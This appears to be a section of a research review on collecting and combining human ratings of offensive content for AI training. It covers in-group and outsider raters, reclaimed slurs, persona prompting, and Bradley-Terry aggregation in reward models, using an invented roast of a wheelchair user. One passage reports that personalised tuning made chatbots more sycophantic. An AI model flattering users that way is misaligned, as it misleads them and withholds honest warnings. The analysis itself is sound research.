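Amplified harm is easiest to understand when group members consider how a word is used but outsiders react only to the word. Some members of a group reclaim a slur by using it among themselves with affection or pride. A classifier trained on general raters' labels may detect the slur but not how it is used. Goyal and colleagues cite research in which Google's Perspective API was more likely to score harmless tweets by drag queens as toxic than tweets by known white supremacists.

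Dialect can cause the same mistake. Classifiers have often flagged ordinary posts in African American English, a variety of English common among Black Americans. To test whether classifiers learned this from white raters, *Annotators with Attitudes* (Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2021) asked 641 Americans how offensive and how racist they found 15 posts. Five were anti-Black, five were harmless posts in African American English, and five contained swearing.

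White and Black raters did not differ significantly in how offensive they found the posts in dialect. Raters' politics mattered more. In a second study, 173 people rated 571 posts, and conservatives found those in dialect more offensive and more racist than other raters did. Conservatives were also more likely to see racism in posts that contained a commonly reclaimed form of the n-word. Hiring Black raters might therefore protect dialect speakers less than a developer would hope, at least if the raters they replace are not especially conservative.

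Reclaimed slurs are harder to judge because members of the targeted groups also disagree about them. In *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026), two of whom had also worked on *ModelCitizens*, asked 21 people from the affected communities to annotate 100 texts for each of three words (the n-word, a slur for gay men, and the "b-word" for women). Participants said whether the word was derogatory and whether a moderation system should report the text as hate speech. They answered the second question twice, first assuming that the text's author belonged to the group and then assuming that the author did not.

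The table gives Krippendorff's alpha, which measures how much the raters of each word agreed. Like Fleiss' kappa, it is 0 when agreement is at chance level and 1 when agreement is perfect.

| Question | Anti-gay slur | B-word | N-word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the word derogatory here? | 0.27 | 0.33 | 0.19 |
| Report it, if the author is in the group? | 0.17 | 0.20 | 0.17 |
| Report it, if the author is not? | 0.24 | 0.25 | −0.06 |

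All of these figures are low, but the negative one may be misleading. If nearly everyone wanted to report nearly every use of the n-word by outsiders, alpha would be close to zero despite the consensus, because it corrects for chance agreement, which is high when nearly all answers are the same.

Some of the disagreement came from missing context. One tweet joked about women wanting a "lemonade moment", which one rater took as a reference to Beyoncé and another found meaningless. In a few texts, the anti-gay slur was British slang for a cigarette. Other disagreements were related to the raters' own lives. The researchers interviewed seven raters, including a trans person who did not use the anti-gay slur because it seemed to belong to gay men, although the study counted that rater as an insider.

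The researchers recruited through organisations for Black, queer and female AI researchers, so participants had fairly similar education and professional interests. A broader sample might well disagree more. The exact figures are also unreliable, because six to nine people rated each word and those who rated the b-word left nearly 12% of the required answers blank.

Perspective's scores matched raters' judgments of the n-word much better when raters assumed the author was not Black. The average gap between Perspective's score for a text and the share of raters who would report it was 0.14 in that case, and 0.42 when raters assumed the author was Black. For the b-word, which many people now use casually, the gap was similar whether or not raters assumed the author belonged to the targeted group.

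This is a problem for chatbots, which belong to no group. Some of the community may think that a user who asks for lyrics containing a reclaimed slur is entitled to use the word, but a chatbot can't check who is asking. It could guess, but Chance and colleagues oppose predicting authors' identities because it would support surveillance. In Colin's case, a disabled comedian might call himself a "crip" on stage. Even if every wheelchair user in a panel approved of that joke, they might not approve of the same word in a speech by Colin's non-disabled colleague.

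### Averages and individual raters

Even a real gap between groups says little about any one member. In Pabian's experiment, people rated stereotypes about their own gender 0.27 points more offensive, and ratings within each condition had a standard deviation of about 1.32. The gap is therefore about 0.2 standard deviations, a figure that statisticians call *d*. If the ratings follow a bell curve, the chance that a random person who read about their own gender gave a higher rating than a random person who read about the other one is

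Φ(*d* ÷ √2) = Φ(0.14) ≈ 0.56

where Φ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given value. A coin toss would give 0.50. Anyone who predicted a person's rating from whether the comment attacked that person's gender would do barely better than guessing.

Raters' beliefs predict their ratings much better than their race does. In Sap and colleagues' larger sample, Black raters gave the anti-Black posts an average of 3.85 out of 5 for offensiveness, and white raters gave them 3.59. The gap is 0.30 standard deviations, which in this sample corresponds to about 1% of the variation in ratings. Raters who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs tended to rate the posts as less offensive, with a correlation of −0.51, which corresponds to about 26% of the variation. Black and white raters did not differ significantly in how racist they found the posts.

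The comparison slightly favors beliefs over race because the belief scale overlaps with the posts. The scale measures resentment of minorities and denial that racial inequality exists, and one of the posts asked why there was no white history month. People who agree with a post are less likely to call it offensive. Still, a company that records its raters' race but not their views omits most of what distinguishes one rater from another.

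Other research also finds large differences between individuals. Salminen and colleagues found that interpretations of online hate vary by country, but more by individual. *The Origin and Value of Disagreement Among Data Labelers* (2021) reports that people's age and personality were related to how they answered questions about hateful content. Extraversion and agreeableness, for example, affected answers about whether a post made groundless accusations or stirred up fear of a group.

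A panel's make-up still matters, because individual differences tend to cancel out as a panel grows but a difference between groups does not. Given Pabian's spread, averaging 100 raters reduces the random error from 1.32 points to about 0.13, while a group difference of 0.27 points remains. A company that uses thousands of out-group raters will therefore get a very precise estimate of outsiders' views, but that estimate could still differ from the targeted group's views.

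### Membership as a stand-in for being a target

In-group raters are useful substitutes for targets only if the content could plausibly have been aimed at them, and broad categories often include people for whom this isn't true. Two thirds of the Muslim raters in *ModelCitizens* were men, although some of the posts were about women who wear the hijab. A Muslim man may know far more about such remarks than a Christian does, but strangers don't harass him for wearing a headscarf. A dataset that sorts people by religion would also count a Sikh man as an outsider, even if he had been abused by someone who took him for a Muslim.

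Many people belong to several groups, but studies usually have to assign them to one. Goyal and colleagues placed each rater in a single pool to keep the pools from overlapping. A Black lesbian could therefore be an African American rater or an LGBTQ rater but not both, although a comment about Black lesbians would concern her more than it would almost anyone else in either pool.

Members may also have absorbed prejudice against their own group, as the same researchers point out, or may dislike other members. For example, a wheelchair user who is proud of never complaining might have little patience with one who does. Members also differ in how often they have been abused, and ratings in the survey by Kumar and colleagues varied with this.

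Ratings by group members work least well as a substitute for the victim's own judgment when the content is about an individual. Wheelchair users can tell a company whether a joke repeats something they have heard many times, and a panel of them would probably catch insults that other raters miss. But they can't say whether Colin minds. If the line about his never standing up for his colleagues in meetings hurts him because it suggests he is a coward, they have no special knowledge of that harm.

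## Ways to bring the target's view out of ordinary raters and language models

Many companies have crowd workers and language models but no panel of wheelchair users to consult. Researchers have tried to get something closer to the target's view from both sources. Some help raters recall their own experience before rating, some ask raters to predict how other people would rate, and some tell a language model to answer as a member of the targeted group. None of the main studies checked its results against ratings from the people the content targeted.

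### Recalling experience before rating

The idea behind AXLE, the procedure that Munir and colleagues tested, is that raters often have relevant experience but don't think of it while working quickly through a list of posts. It has four steps:

1. The rater reads a short story about a public dispute. Before posts about religion, for example, the story is about a bakery that faces hostile reviews and a boycott after celebrating a minority's holiday.
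2. An AI interviewer asks about the rater's life, one question at a time, for at most five turns. It steers towards seven subjects, including language, class, race and disability, without ever listing them.
3. A language model turns the answers into a first-person account of at least 120 words, keeping the rater's own phrases where possible. The rater can reread this account while working.
4. The rater scores ten posts from "not harmful" (1) to "clearly harmful" (5) and explains each score in at least 50 words.

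The study had 104 raters, who made 1,040 annotations. Sixty went through all four steps, and 44 went straight to the rating. The average harm rating was 3.12 with the procedure and 2.78 without it, and the share of "clearly harmful" ratings was 17.3% with it and 9.5% without it.

Recruiting people for their experience of the subject did not have this effect. Half of the raters had direct experience, such as migrants who rated posts about immigration. Their harm ratings did not differ reliably from those of the other half (p = .61, meaning chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 61% of the time). With 52 people in each group, the study could have missed a small difference.

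Munir and colleagues conclude that experience affects ratings mainly when something brings it to mind. But the experience raters recalled was often different from the target's. For the posts about gender, the raters without relevant experience were all heterosexual men, and after the interview some of them explained their ratings by citing class or where they grew up. If a non-disabled rater went through AXLE before reading Colin's roast, the interview might bring back a memory of being mocked for an accent. The rater could become more alert to humiliation as a result, but wouldn't learn anything about wheelchair jokes.

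The interviewer can also distort what raters remember. The researchers compared 12 of the first-person accounts with the conversations they were based on and found that five contained something the conversation did not support. These raters then worked with a slightly inaccurate account of their own experiences beside them.

Raters who used AXLE agreed less with one another. Krippendorff's alpha fell from 0.111 to 0.066 overall, although it rose slightly for posts about immigration. The team welcomes the lower agreement because it wants to record how differently people read the same post. Lower agreement would be a drawback for a company that wants its staff to apply one written policy consistently.

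The posts were deliberately ambiguous. They contained no slurs or threats, and each had to sound like ordinary opinion to an outsider but allow a different reading by someone with experience of the subject. One was "There's nothing wrong with wanting your hometown to stay recognizable." A rater's background is most likely to matter on such posts, so the team treats its results as an upper limit on how much difference AXLE would make on ordinary content.

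### Did raters give the answers they thought the researchers wanted?

Munir and colleagues acknowledge that the higher ratings could be a demand effect, in which participants guess what a study is looking for and supply it. Someone who has just told an interviewer about being treated as a foreigner can guess that the researchers expect this to matter. For every post, the researchers invited both groups to say whether their identity or experience had affected their reading, but the comparison group had a weaker clue because nobody had interviewed them about their lives beforehand.

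The team's main argument against a demand effect is that the ratings became more varied. If everyone had followed the same hint, the ratings should have become more alike. But some people take hints more readily than others, which would also spread the ratings out.

The argument is also weakest where harm ratings rose most. For posts about religion, the average rose from 2.53 to 3.33 while the spread stayed roughly the same. Raters moved together towards a harsher view, as they would under a demand effect. The posts about gender are better evidence for AXLE. With AXLE, raters said these posts felt more relevant to their own lives and disagreed more about them, but the average harm rating hardly changed (from 2.94 to 2.88). A general wish to please the researchers would have raised those ratings too. Only 24 people rated each of these two sets, so neither result is firm.

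The story about the bakery may itself have affected the ratings. Raters who had just read about a boycott over a religious holiday might see more harm in a post about religion, even if the interview had no effect. The comparison group read no story, so the study can't separate the story's effect from the interview's. A better comparison group would read the same story and then chat for equally long about something unrelated. Researchers could also include some plainly harmless posts, since higher ratings for those would suggest that raters were being stricter about everything. AXLE's posts couldn't serve this purpose, because all 30 were ambiguous by design.

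Even without a demand effect, a higher rating isn't necessarily closer to the target's. To find out, researchers would need people who had been the targets of such posts to rate them too. For each post, the gap is the rater's score minus the target's, and

average squared error = (average gap)² + variance of the gaps

Suppose that targets rate two posts 2 and 4, and ordinary raters give both a 2. The gaps are 0 and −2. The squared average gap is 1 and the variance of the gaps is 1, so the error, which is their sum, is 2. If AXLE then leads raters to give both posts a 3, the gaps become 1 and −1. The average gap is now 0 but the variance is still 1, so the error halves to 1, even though raters still can't tell the bad post from the mild one. A company could get the same improvement without AXLE by adding a point to every score. AXLE would be worth using only if it reduced the variance of the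 gaps, and nobody has measured that.

The procedure isn't very expensive. The median session lasted 51.4 minutes with AXLE and 43.8 without it. The extra time adds about two Canadian dollars per rater at the study's pay of 15 to 20 dollars an hour. The team suggests that a platform could interview each worker once per subject and reuse the resulting account for hundreds of posts.

### Reflecting on a rating afterwards

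*Label from Somewhere* (Arzberger, Offerman and colleagues, 2026) describes reflexive annotating, in which raters think about their background mostly after giving a rating. Thirty crowd workers noted their ethnicity, gender and any disability, and how these had affected their lives. They then rated the fairness of two advertisements, one for a secretarial job and one for beauty products. Finally, they highlighted the phrases that had influenced them, linked each phrase to parts of their identity, and explained the connection.

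The study had no comparison group and no questions about harm, so it can't show whether reflection changes harm ratings. It does show what raters draw on. One woman first called the job advertisement "very fair", then noticed that its demand for native English speakers would exclude people who speak perfect English as a second language. A man who had never met discrimination in hiring said he could easily put himself in the place of someone who had. Another man admitted some difficulty relating to the experiences of ethnic minorities.

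A company could use such notes to separate ratings based on experience from ratings based on imagination. It would then have to check whether the ratings based on experience are closer to targets' ratings. The notes aren't always reliable. For example, one woman wrote about people who couldn't afford the beauty products but marked her gender as the relevant part of her identity.

Reflexive annotating takes much longer per item than AXLE. Workers spent an average of 32 minutes on two texts and earned £9 an hour, so each worker cost about £4.80. Arzberger and colleagues suggest reserving the method for difficult or high-stakes cases.

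In *Labeling in Their Shoes*, Kwon, Clark and colleagues (2025) prime raters to consider another person's point of view before labelling sexist material. They are concerned that crowd workers disagree with one another and with experts. Experts are easier to find than targets, but bringing raters closer to experts does not necessarily bring them closer to women who receive sexist messages.

### Predicting other people's ratings

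A company can also ask raters what someone else would think. In *Vicarious Offense and Noise Audit of Offensive Speech Classifiers*, Weerasooriya, Zampieri and colleagues (2023) did this with 2,310 YouTube comments on American news videos. About 20 people judged each comment, including at least six Democrats, six Republicans and six Independents. Each rater said how offensive they found the comment and how offensive they thought supporters of the other parties would find it. The researchers call the predicted reaction "vicarious offense".

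They measured accuracy with Cohen's kappa, which is like Fleiss' kappa but compares two sets of labels (0 is again chance level). The table compares each party's predictions with what the other party said. It also shows how well the predictors would have done if they had given their own opinion instead.

| Who predicted whose reaction | General comments: prediction / own opinion | Comments on abortion: prediction / own opinion |
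|---|---|---|
| Republicans, of Democrats | 0.38 / 0.34 | −0.05 / 0.05 |
| Independents, of Democrats | 0.46 / 0.43 | 0.00 / 0.03 |
| Democrats, of Republicans | 0.37 / 0.34 | −0.01 / 0.05 |
| Independents, of Republicans | 0.35 / 0.39 | 0.15 / 0.36 |
| Republicans, of Independents | 0.37 / 0.39 | 0.18 / 0.36 |
| Democrats, of Independents | 0.43 / 0.43 | −0.04 / 0.03 |

For general comments, asking people to predict improved the match by at most 0.04 over using their own opinions, and in two cases made it slightly worse. For comments about abortion, it never helped. Independents and Republicans had fairly similar opinions about those comments but evidently didn't realise it, so their predictions were much less accurate than their own opinions would have been. The psychology experiments on perspective-taking gave a similar result.

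For comments about guns, the kappas were all close to zero, both for predictions and for raters' own opinions. If nearly all the comments about abortion and guns got the same label, as may have happened with the n-word ratings, the figures may make the parties look further apart than they were.

Republicans and Independents agreed fairly well about which comments on abortion would offend Democrats (0.57), but their predictions were unrelated to what Democrats said. A company that checked only whether its predictors agreed with one another would have trusted these predictions more than most of the others.

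It is harder to say which party predicts best. Weerasooriya and colleagues concluded that Republicans were the worst at it. All six of them then took part in a reanalysis, *Rater Cohesion and Quality from a Vicarious Perspective* (Pandita, Weerasooriya and colleagues, 2024), which used other measures of agreement and found that Democrats were the worst. Independents did well in the reanalysis, and a company with little money might be tempted to hire more of them. Pandita and colleagues warn against this where people use "dog whistles", coded insults that most readers don't notice, since raters can't predict that an insult will hurt if they don't recognise it.

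These raters were predicting how members of political parties would react, and a Democrat who dislikes a comment isn't necessarily its target. *Exploring the Cost-Effectiveness of Perspective Taking in Crowdsourcing Subjective Assessment* (Duan, Li and colleagues, 2025) studied something closer to in-group ratings. For each of 120 online comments, at least 50 members of the relevant group (women or men) said whether they personally found it toxic, and other people estimated what percentage of that group would say so.

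*From Fallback to Frontline* (Amin, Tian and colleagues, 2026) added ratings and predictions by non-binary people and analysed the errors. People usually guessed too low, so a company that relied on their predictions would miss some harm. They also predicted less accurately for genders other than their own, and women's predictions about men were particularly poor.

Predictions cost little to collect. Weerasooriya and colleagues paid 10 cents per comment for a set of answers that included the rater's own opinion and two predictions. Raters don't have to reveal painful memories, so most of the risk of distress comes from reading the content. To validate the method, researchers would ask real targets about the same items and check whether the predictions match the targets' answers better than the raters' own opinions do. For example, a rater who would give the wheelchair joke a 2 might predict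 that Colin would give it a 4, and researchers would need Colin's own rating to tell which number was closer.

### Asking a language model to answer for the group

Persona prompting means telling a language model to answer as a particular kind of person, such as a wheelchair user. Gajewska, Derbent and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithmic Fairness in NLP*, tested this on 1,200 statements from ToxiGen, a collection of machine-written remarks that *ModelCitizens* also drew on. They had Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash judge whether each statement was hate speech, answering as a member of the targeted group, as an outsider (a white person, a Catholic, a straight person or a man), and with no persona.

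| Statements about | Hate missed by in-group persona | Hate missed by out-group persona | Hate missed with no persona |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black people | 42% | 44% | 33% |
| Mexican people | 70% | 73% | 62% |
| Muslims | 59% | 61% | 48% |
| Jewish people | 60% | 60% | 50% |
| LGBTQ people | 65% | 75% | 60% |
| Women | 60% | 69% | 46% |

Gajewska and colleagues emphasise that the in-group personas did at least as well as the out-group ones. But the model missed the least hate when it had no persona. It then raised more false alarms in most cases, particularly for statements about Jewish people, but still had the best F1 score, which accounts for both kinds of error, for all six groups. The researchers write that results without a persona typically fell between those for the in-group and out-group personas, but this does not match their figures for these simple personas.

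They also tried richer personas. A model looked up Wikipedia articles related to the statement and invented a character with beliefs and a life story, such as a devout Catholic from a small town who worries about immigration. With these, the in-group persona beat the model without a persona for four of the six groups. However, on statements about Black and Mexican people, the white persona beat both the model without a persona and the Black and Mexican personas. The Wikipedia articles may have helped more than the identity did. Giving the same articles to a model with no persona would test this.

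A bigger problem is that Gajewska and colleagues counted a judgment as correct if it matched the labels of crowd workers, who did not necessarily belong to the targeted group. In *ModelCitizens*, in-group and out-group raters disagreed on more than a quarter of posts built from such statements. If a model answered exactly as Muslims would, it would be marked wrong whenever Muslims disagreed with the crowd workers.

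Earlier research had suggested that personas would help little. Munir and colleagues cite Hu and Collier (2024), who found that persona prompts reproduced only a small fraction of the variation between annotators. In 2023, Weerasooriya and colleagues had GPT-3.5 play a supporter of one party and predict what would offend supporters of another. Its answers matched those of automatic classifiers better than those of people. Models have improved a great deal since then, but *Robust Persona-Aware Toxicity Detection with Prompt Optimization and Learned Ensembling* (2026) reports that toxicity detection still worked better for some personas than for others under every method tested.

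A model may also imitate what outsiders think a group is like. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024), in *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten*, tested this with 3,200 people and four models from 2023. They asked the models to answer as members of a group, then compared the answers with those of real members and those of outsiders pretending to be members. For a question about what life in the group is like, they made 24 comparisons per identity (six measures for each of four models). The models' answers were significantly closer to the outsiders' imitations in 18 comparisons for people with impaired vision and in 16 for non-binary people.

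When GPT-4 played a person with impaired vision, one of its answers about immigration mentioned not being able to see pictures of crowds at the border. A model playing a wheelchair user might mention the wheelchair in every answer, even when asked about spreadsheet jokes. Wang and colleagues think this happens because text that names a group is often written about its members and seldom by them. Giving the model a personal name that suggests an identity, instead of a group label, often brought its answers closer to those of real members but did not remove the problem.

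No such effect appeared when the models judged whether messages were toxic, because the personas hardly changed the answers on that task. This should give a company little reassurance, since an in-group persona that produces the same rating as any other persona adds nothing about the target's view.

### Asking a model for a percentage

A model can estimate what percentage of women would object to a comment, instead of answering as one woman. Amin and colleagues tested this with recent models and got much better results. A model's single estimate of women's ratings was about as accurate as the average of three to five women's own answers. The models also predicted ratings more accurately than people did, including members of the group whose ratings were being predicted.

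Three to five women is a low bar, however. If a share *p* of women would call a comment toxic, the typical error from asking *k* randomly chosen women is

√(*p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *k*)

If 30% of women would call a comment toxic, an estimate of that share from four women has a typical error of √(0.3 × 0.7 ÷ 4), or about 23 percentage points. With 50 women, the error falls to about 6 points. A company that can afford only a handful of raters from the target group per item may do as well with a language model, but one that can afford dozens should ask them.

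Amin and colleagues showed that the models did worse for rarer and more narrowly defined groups. They used DICES, a dataset in which more than 100 people judged the safety of each chatbot conversation. People were also better than most models at spotting comments that men and non-binary people judge differently. Wheelchair users weren't among the groups tested, but text by and about them is scarcer than text about women, so the models' estimates for them may well be less accurate.

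Turning on a model's reasoning mode sometimes made its estimates worse. The model would apply a definition of toxicity instead of estimating how many people would object. Adding a company's policy to the prompt might cause the same problem, since the model could judge whether Colin's roast breaks the rules instead of estimating how wheelchair users would take it.

Models are cheap to run on large numbers of items and expose no rater to abuse, which Wang and colleagues accept as a possible reason for using them. Validation would still require human ratings that the model had not been given. Amin and colleagues come closest, because they compared estimates with the answers of real group members. To validate estimates of targets' views, researchers would need answers from people who had received the abuse. The test should include items on which those people disagree with the general public,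 because a model that repeats the majority view would do well on the rest.

### Protecting the people who rate

Reading abuse for a living can be harmful, whatever instructions raters are given. Pandita and colleagues note that people who labelled content to make ChatGPT safer have raised concerns about mental trauma. Weerasooriya and colleagues limited each batch to 30 comments and drew a third of them from comments that nearly all automatic classifiers had labelled inoffensive. They expected a batch to take 15 minutes, which would have meant pay of $12 an hour, but it took 23 minutes and median pay was $7.80 an hour.

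Methods that draw on raters' lives can also press them on painful subjects. Some of Munir and colleagues' raters told the AI interviewer about discrimination, religious hostility or an insecure immigration status. The team limited the conversation to five turns, ended it gently and says that it didn't pressure people who gave thin answers about sensitive subjects. But it also instructed the interviewer to respond to any answer of 12 words or fewer by asking for a specific moment or memory. Someone who kept an answer short because the subject was painful could therefore be asked for more detail about it.

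Some workers in the study by Arzberger and colleagues also held back. One worker's whole explanation was "Women". The researchers interpret such answers as a choice not to put in more effort or emotion, though a bored worker would write the same thing. If a company rejects short explanations as poor work, it may lose the raters with the most painful experience of the subject. It could instead let people skip personal questions without losing pay, and ask for consent again before the personal part begins, as the deepfake survey did.

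Privacy is a further concern. One of Arzberger and colleagues' interviewees was uncomfortable until she heard that the recruitment site would not share her data. Another found it easier to be open because he was alone at his computer. Even without names, a few details about religion, disability and migration can identify someone. Reusing AXLE's accounts across tasks would save money and spare raters from telling the same story twice, but the platform would have to store records of its workers' most personal experiences.

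## Combining conflicting ratings in preference data

A reward model gives each response a single score, even when the raters who compared the responses disagreed. That score depends on how much each rater's choice counts. Developers often don't decide this deliberately, but pool all the choices and fit a standard formula to them, so the result depends on which raters were in the pool.

### From choices to scores

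The standard formula is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives the chance that a rater prefers response A to response B:

P(A preferred to B) = 1/(1 + exp(−(*r*A − *r*B)))

Here *r*A and *r*B are the rewards, or scores, of the two responses, and exp(*x*) is the number *e* (about 2.718) raised to the power *x*. Only the gap between the rewards matters. If it is 0, the chance is 50%. If A is ahead by 1, the chance is 73%, and if A is ahead by 2, it is 88%. Developers fit the model by looking for the rewards that make the recorded choices most likely. For a single pair of responses, they can simply turn the formula around:

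*r*A − *r*B = ln(share preferring A ÷ share preferring B)

where ln is the natural logarithm.

In an invented example, the office worker asks for Colin's roast. Reply A politely declines, and reply B is a roast with a wheelchair joke. Wheelchair users make up 8% of the raters. Of these in-group raters, 75% prefer reply A, as do 25% of the other raters. The pooled share who prefer A is 0.08 × 0.75 + 0.92 × 0.25 = 0.29.

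| Whose choices count | Share preferring to decline | Reward gap (decline minus roast) |
|---|---|---|
| All raters, pooled | 29% | −0.90 |
| In-group raters only | 75% | +1.10 |
| Both groups, with equal weight | 50% | 0 |

Although the raters' choices are the same in every row, the chatbot learns to write the roast from the pooled data and to decline from the wheelchair users' choices. With equal weights, it learns nothing about which reply is better.

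Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that this method treats raters as interchangeable and their disagreements as noise. The fitted reward is therefore the same whether raters disagree with each other or are each unsure. For example, the pooled gap would also be −0.90 if every rater, wheelchair user or not, had a 29% chance of choosing the reply that declines.

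Training can then exaggerate the gap. In the usual method, the new probability of a reply is proportional to

old probability × exp(*β* × reward)

where *β* is a number that the developer sets. Suppose that the chatbot was at first equally likely to decline and to write the roast. If *β* is 1, it ends up declining 29% of the time, just as the raters would. If *β* is 5, it declines about 1% of the time, although nearly a third of the raters wanted it to.

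### Three replies instead of two

With more than two replies, the formula acts as a voting rule. *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) proves that a Bradley-Terry model fitted to the preferences of people who differ in ways the data doesn't record combines those preferences by Borda count, which scores each reply by the share of raters who prefer it to another reply, averaged over all the other replies. The result assumes unlimited data and a reward model that can give any reply any score.

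Suppose 55 of 100 raters rank the wheelchair roast first, a roast about Colin's spreadsheets second, and declining third. The other 45 rank the spreadsheet roast first, declining second, and the wheelchair roast third.

| Reply | Preferred to wheelchair roast | Preferred to spreadsheet roast | Preferred to declining | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wheelchair roast | – | 55% | 55% | 55% |
| Spreadsheet roast | 45% | – | 100% | 72.5% |
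| Declining | 45% | 0% | – | 22.5% |

The spreadsheet roast wins, although most raters prefer the wheelchair roast. Borda count favours replies that few people object to, which can protect a minority, but this protection depends on which replies the raters saw. If the company had not generated a reply that declines, only the two roasts would remain, and the wheelchair roast would win by 55 to 45. Near-copies of a reply can also change the scores, and Halpern and colleagues describe a weighted version of Borda count that prevents this.

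Many developers first reduce the ratings of each pair to a majority label. This replaces Borda count with the Copeland rule, which ranks replies by how many pairwise comparisons they win. The wheelchair roast wins both of its comparisons, so it now comes first, reversing the outcome under Borda count.

No three rewards could reproduce the percentages in this table. The wheelchair roast beats both other replies by the same narrow margin, which implies those two are equally good, yet all 100 raters prefer the spreadsheet roast to declining. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) examines when a Bradley-Terry model can represent people's preferences.

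Choices between pairs also leave out how strongly people feel. In the 71–29 split between the two replies, if the 71 people would each gain one point of enjoyment from the roast and the 29 would each lose five, writing it does more harm than good (71 − 145 = −74). If the 29 would lose only one point each, it does more good than harm (71 − 29 = 42). The preference data are identical in both cases. Halpern and colleagues report that, under certain assumptions, asking each rater for two comparisons instead of one can recover some of the missing information. They also report that the time people take to choose may carry some of it.

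### Other rules and how they fail

The simplest alternative is to take a majority vote on each item, which the roast wins 71–29. Small panels put the wheelchair users at a further disadvantage. If a company draws five raters at random for each item, the chance that none of them uses a wheelchair is 0.92⁵, or about 66%. Fleisig, Abebe and Klein (2023), in *When the Majority is Wrong*, cite evidence that combined labels match white annotators' opinions better than Black annotators' because typical rater pools contain few Black people.

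A company can correct for this by reweighting. If in-group raters get a share *w* of the total weight, the combined preference for declining is

0.75*w* + 0.25(1 − *w*)

which is above one half only when *w* is. Giving the two groups equal weight means counting each wheelchair user 11.5 times as heavily as each other rater (92 ÷ 8). One careless wheelchair user then does 11.5 times the damage, and a weighted result from 100 raters has about as much random error as an unweighted one from 30. The ratings can't show what *w* should be, which depends on moral arguments about who deserves more say.

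Letting the target group decide means setting *w* to 1, as *ModelCitizens* did when it treated in-group labels as correct. This works badly when a text concerns several groups, and Fleisig and colleagues note that remarks that pit one group against another are especially difficult. It also overrules the quarter of wheelchair users who preferred the roast. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that a reward model, because it scores all replies with one shared set of parameters, can rank a reply lower even when every rater prefers it.

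When in-group raters are scarce, a company could predict their ratings. Fleisig and colleagues built a system to do this, using toxicity ratings collected by Kumar and colleagues. One model predicts how a particular person would rate a comment, based on a short description of that person's background and opinions. Another predicts which group the comment targets. Together they estimate how members of that group would rate it. On a scale from 0 to 4, the estimates missed the group's average rating by 0.59 points, compared with 0.76 for a model given no information about the raters.

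Knowing whether a rater thought toxic posts were a problem helped predict their ratings about as much as knowing their race. The system was weaker at identifying which groups a comment targeted. In a check of 100 comments, it named exactly the right groups for 58% and was at least partly right for 81%. It could easily miss the line about Colin never standing up for anyone, which names no group, and the raters' descriptions did not cover disability. Fleisig and colleagues recommend using such predictions to find items that need more ratings from a community, not to replace its members.

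*Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) has the developer choose the weights openly by filling the seats of a jury, usually 12. The developer might ask for six wheelchair users and six other people. A model predicts how each individual rater in the dataset would judge the item. The software then draws 100 juries that fit the description, averages the predicted ratings within each, and takes the median of those averages. In Colin's case, a jury with six wheelchair users would on average be evenly split, and one with seven would lean towards declining.

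When 16 online moderators designed juries, they included 2.9 times the share of non-white people in the original dataset. Their juries reversed a standard classifier's decision on 13.6% of comments, mostly ones that raters disagreed about more than usual. But Gordon and colleagues acknowledge that a jury of racists would produce a racist classifier, and they suggest publishing each jury's composition. The method also needs enough real raters from each group to learn from, so the software blocks any group that has too few.

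A company could instead keep the whole distribution of ratings. *Dealing with Disagreements* (2021) predicts each annotator's label separately. On seven tasks, combining those predictions afterwards worked at least as well as predicting a single label. But keeping the distribution does not resolve the disagreement. Gordon and colleagues object that a figure such as 29% shows how many people disagree but not who they are. The chatbot also still has to reply, and if it declined 29% of the time, whether Colin heard the wheelchair joke would depend on luck.

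Developers can also train separate reward models for different groups, or even for each user. They then have to decide whose model applies. Personalised chatbots normally adapt to the person typing, who in this case is the office worker, so Colin has no say.

One experiment suggests that personalisation adds little even for users. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) invited back 530 people who had rated chatbot replies two years earlier and had them try several models without knowing which was which. A model tuned to each person's own earlier ratings did only slightly better than one trained on everybody's pooled ratings. Tuning also made the models more sycophantic, and a sycophantic model is unlikely to warn a user that the colleague they are joking about might not find it funny.

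### How likely must harm be?

Choosing whose ratings to use doesn't settle when the chatbot should decline. Let *p* be the chance that the roast would harm Colin, *c*_miss the cost of writing a harmful roast, and *c*_over the cost of refusing a harmless one. Then

expected cost of writing it = *p* × *c*_miss

expected cost of declining = (1 − *p*) × *c*_over

Declining costs less when *p* is above the point where the two are equal:

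*p*\* = *c*_over/(*c*_over + *c*_miss)

If missing harm and over-blocking are equally bad, the threshold is 0.5. It falls to 0.25 if missing harm is three times as bad, and rises to 0.8 if over-blocking is four times as bad.

Suppose the shares from the example are now the shares of raters who call the roast harmful, and the company uses them as its estimate of *p*.

| Ratings used to estimate *p* | Threshold 0.25 | Threshold 0.50 | Threshold 0.80 |
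|---|---|---|---|
| All raters, pooled (0.29) | Decline | Write | Write |
| Both groups equally (0.50) | Decline | Either | Write |
| In-group raters only (0.75) | Decline | Decline | Write |

The choice of raters determines the row, and how bad the company considers each kind of mistake determines the column. A company can therefore write the roast after consulting only wheelchair users, or refuse it after pooling everybody's ratings. If it tells the public only that it asked the affected community, it leaves out how it weighed the mistakes. The estimate of *p* is also rough, because Colin might enjoy a joke that 75% of wheelchair users object to.

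Ordinary preference training has no setting for how bad each mistake is. The reward gap changes sign at a share of 50%, which assumes that missing harm and declining unnecessarily are equally bad. A developer who disagreed could add ln(*c*_miss ÷ *c*_over) to the reward for declining, where each *c* measures how bad that mistake is. If missing harm is three times as bad, this adds 1.10 and changes the pooled gap from −0.90 to +0.20, so the chatbot would learn to decline from the existing ratings.

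Researchers often set the threshold for counting content as toxic with little discussion. Kumar and colleagues counted ratings of "moderately toxic" and above, while Gordon and colleagues, using the same ratings, started at "slightly toxic". Participants rated 53% of the material "not toxic", 39% slightly or moderately toxic, and 8% very or extremely toxic. A threshold of "slightly toxic" would therefore catch 47% of the material, and a threshold of "very toxic" only 8%.

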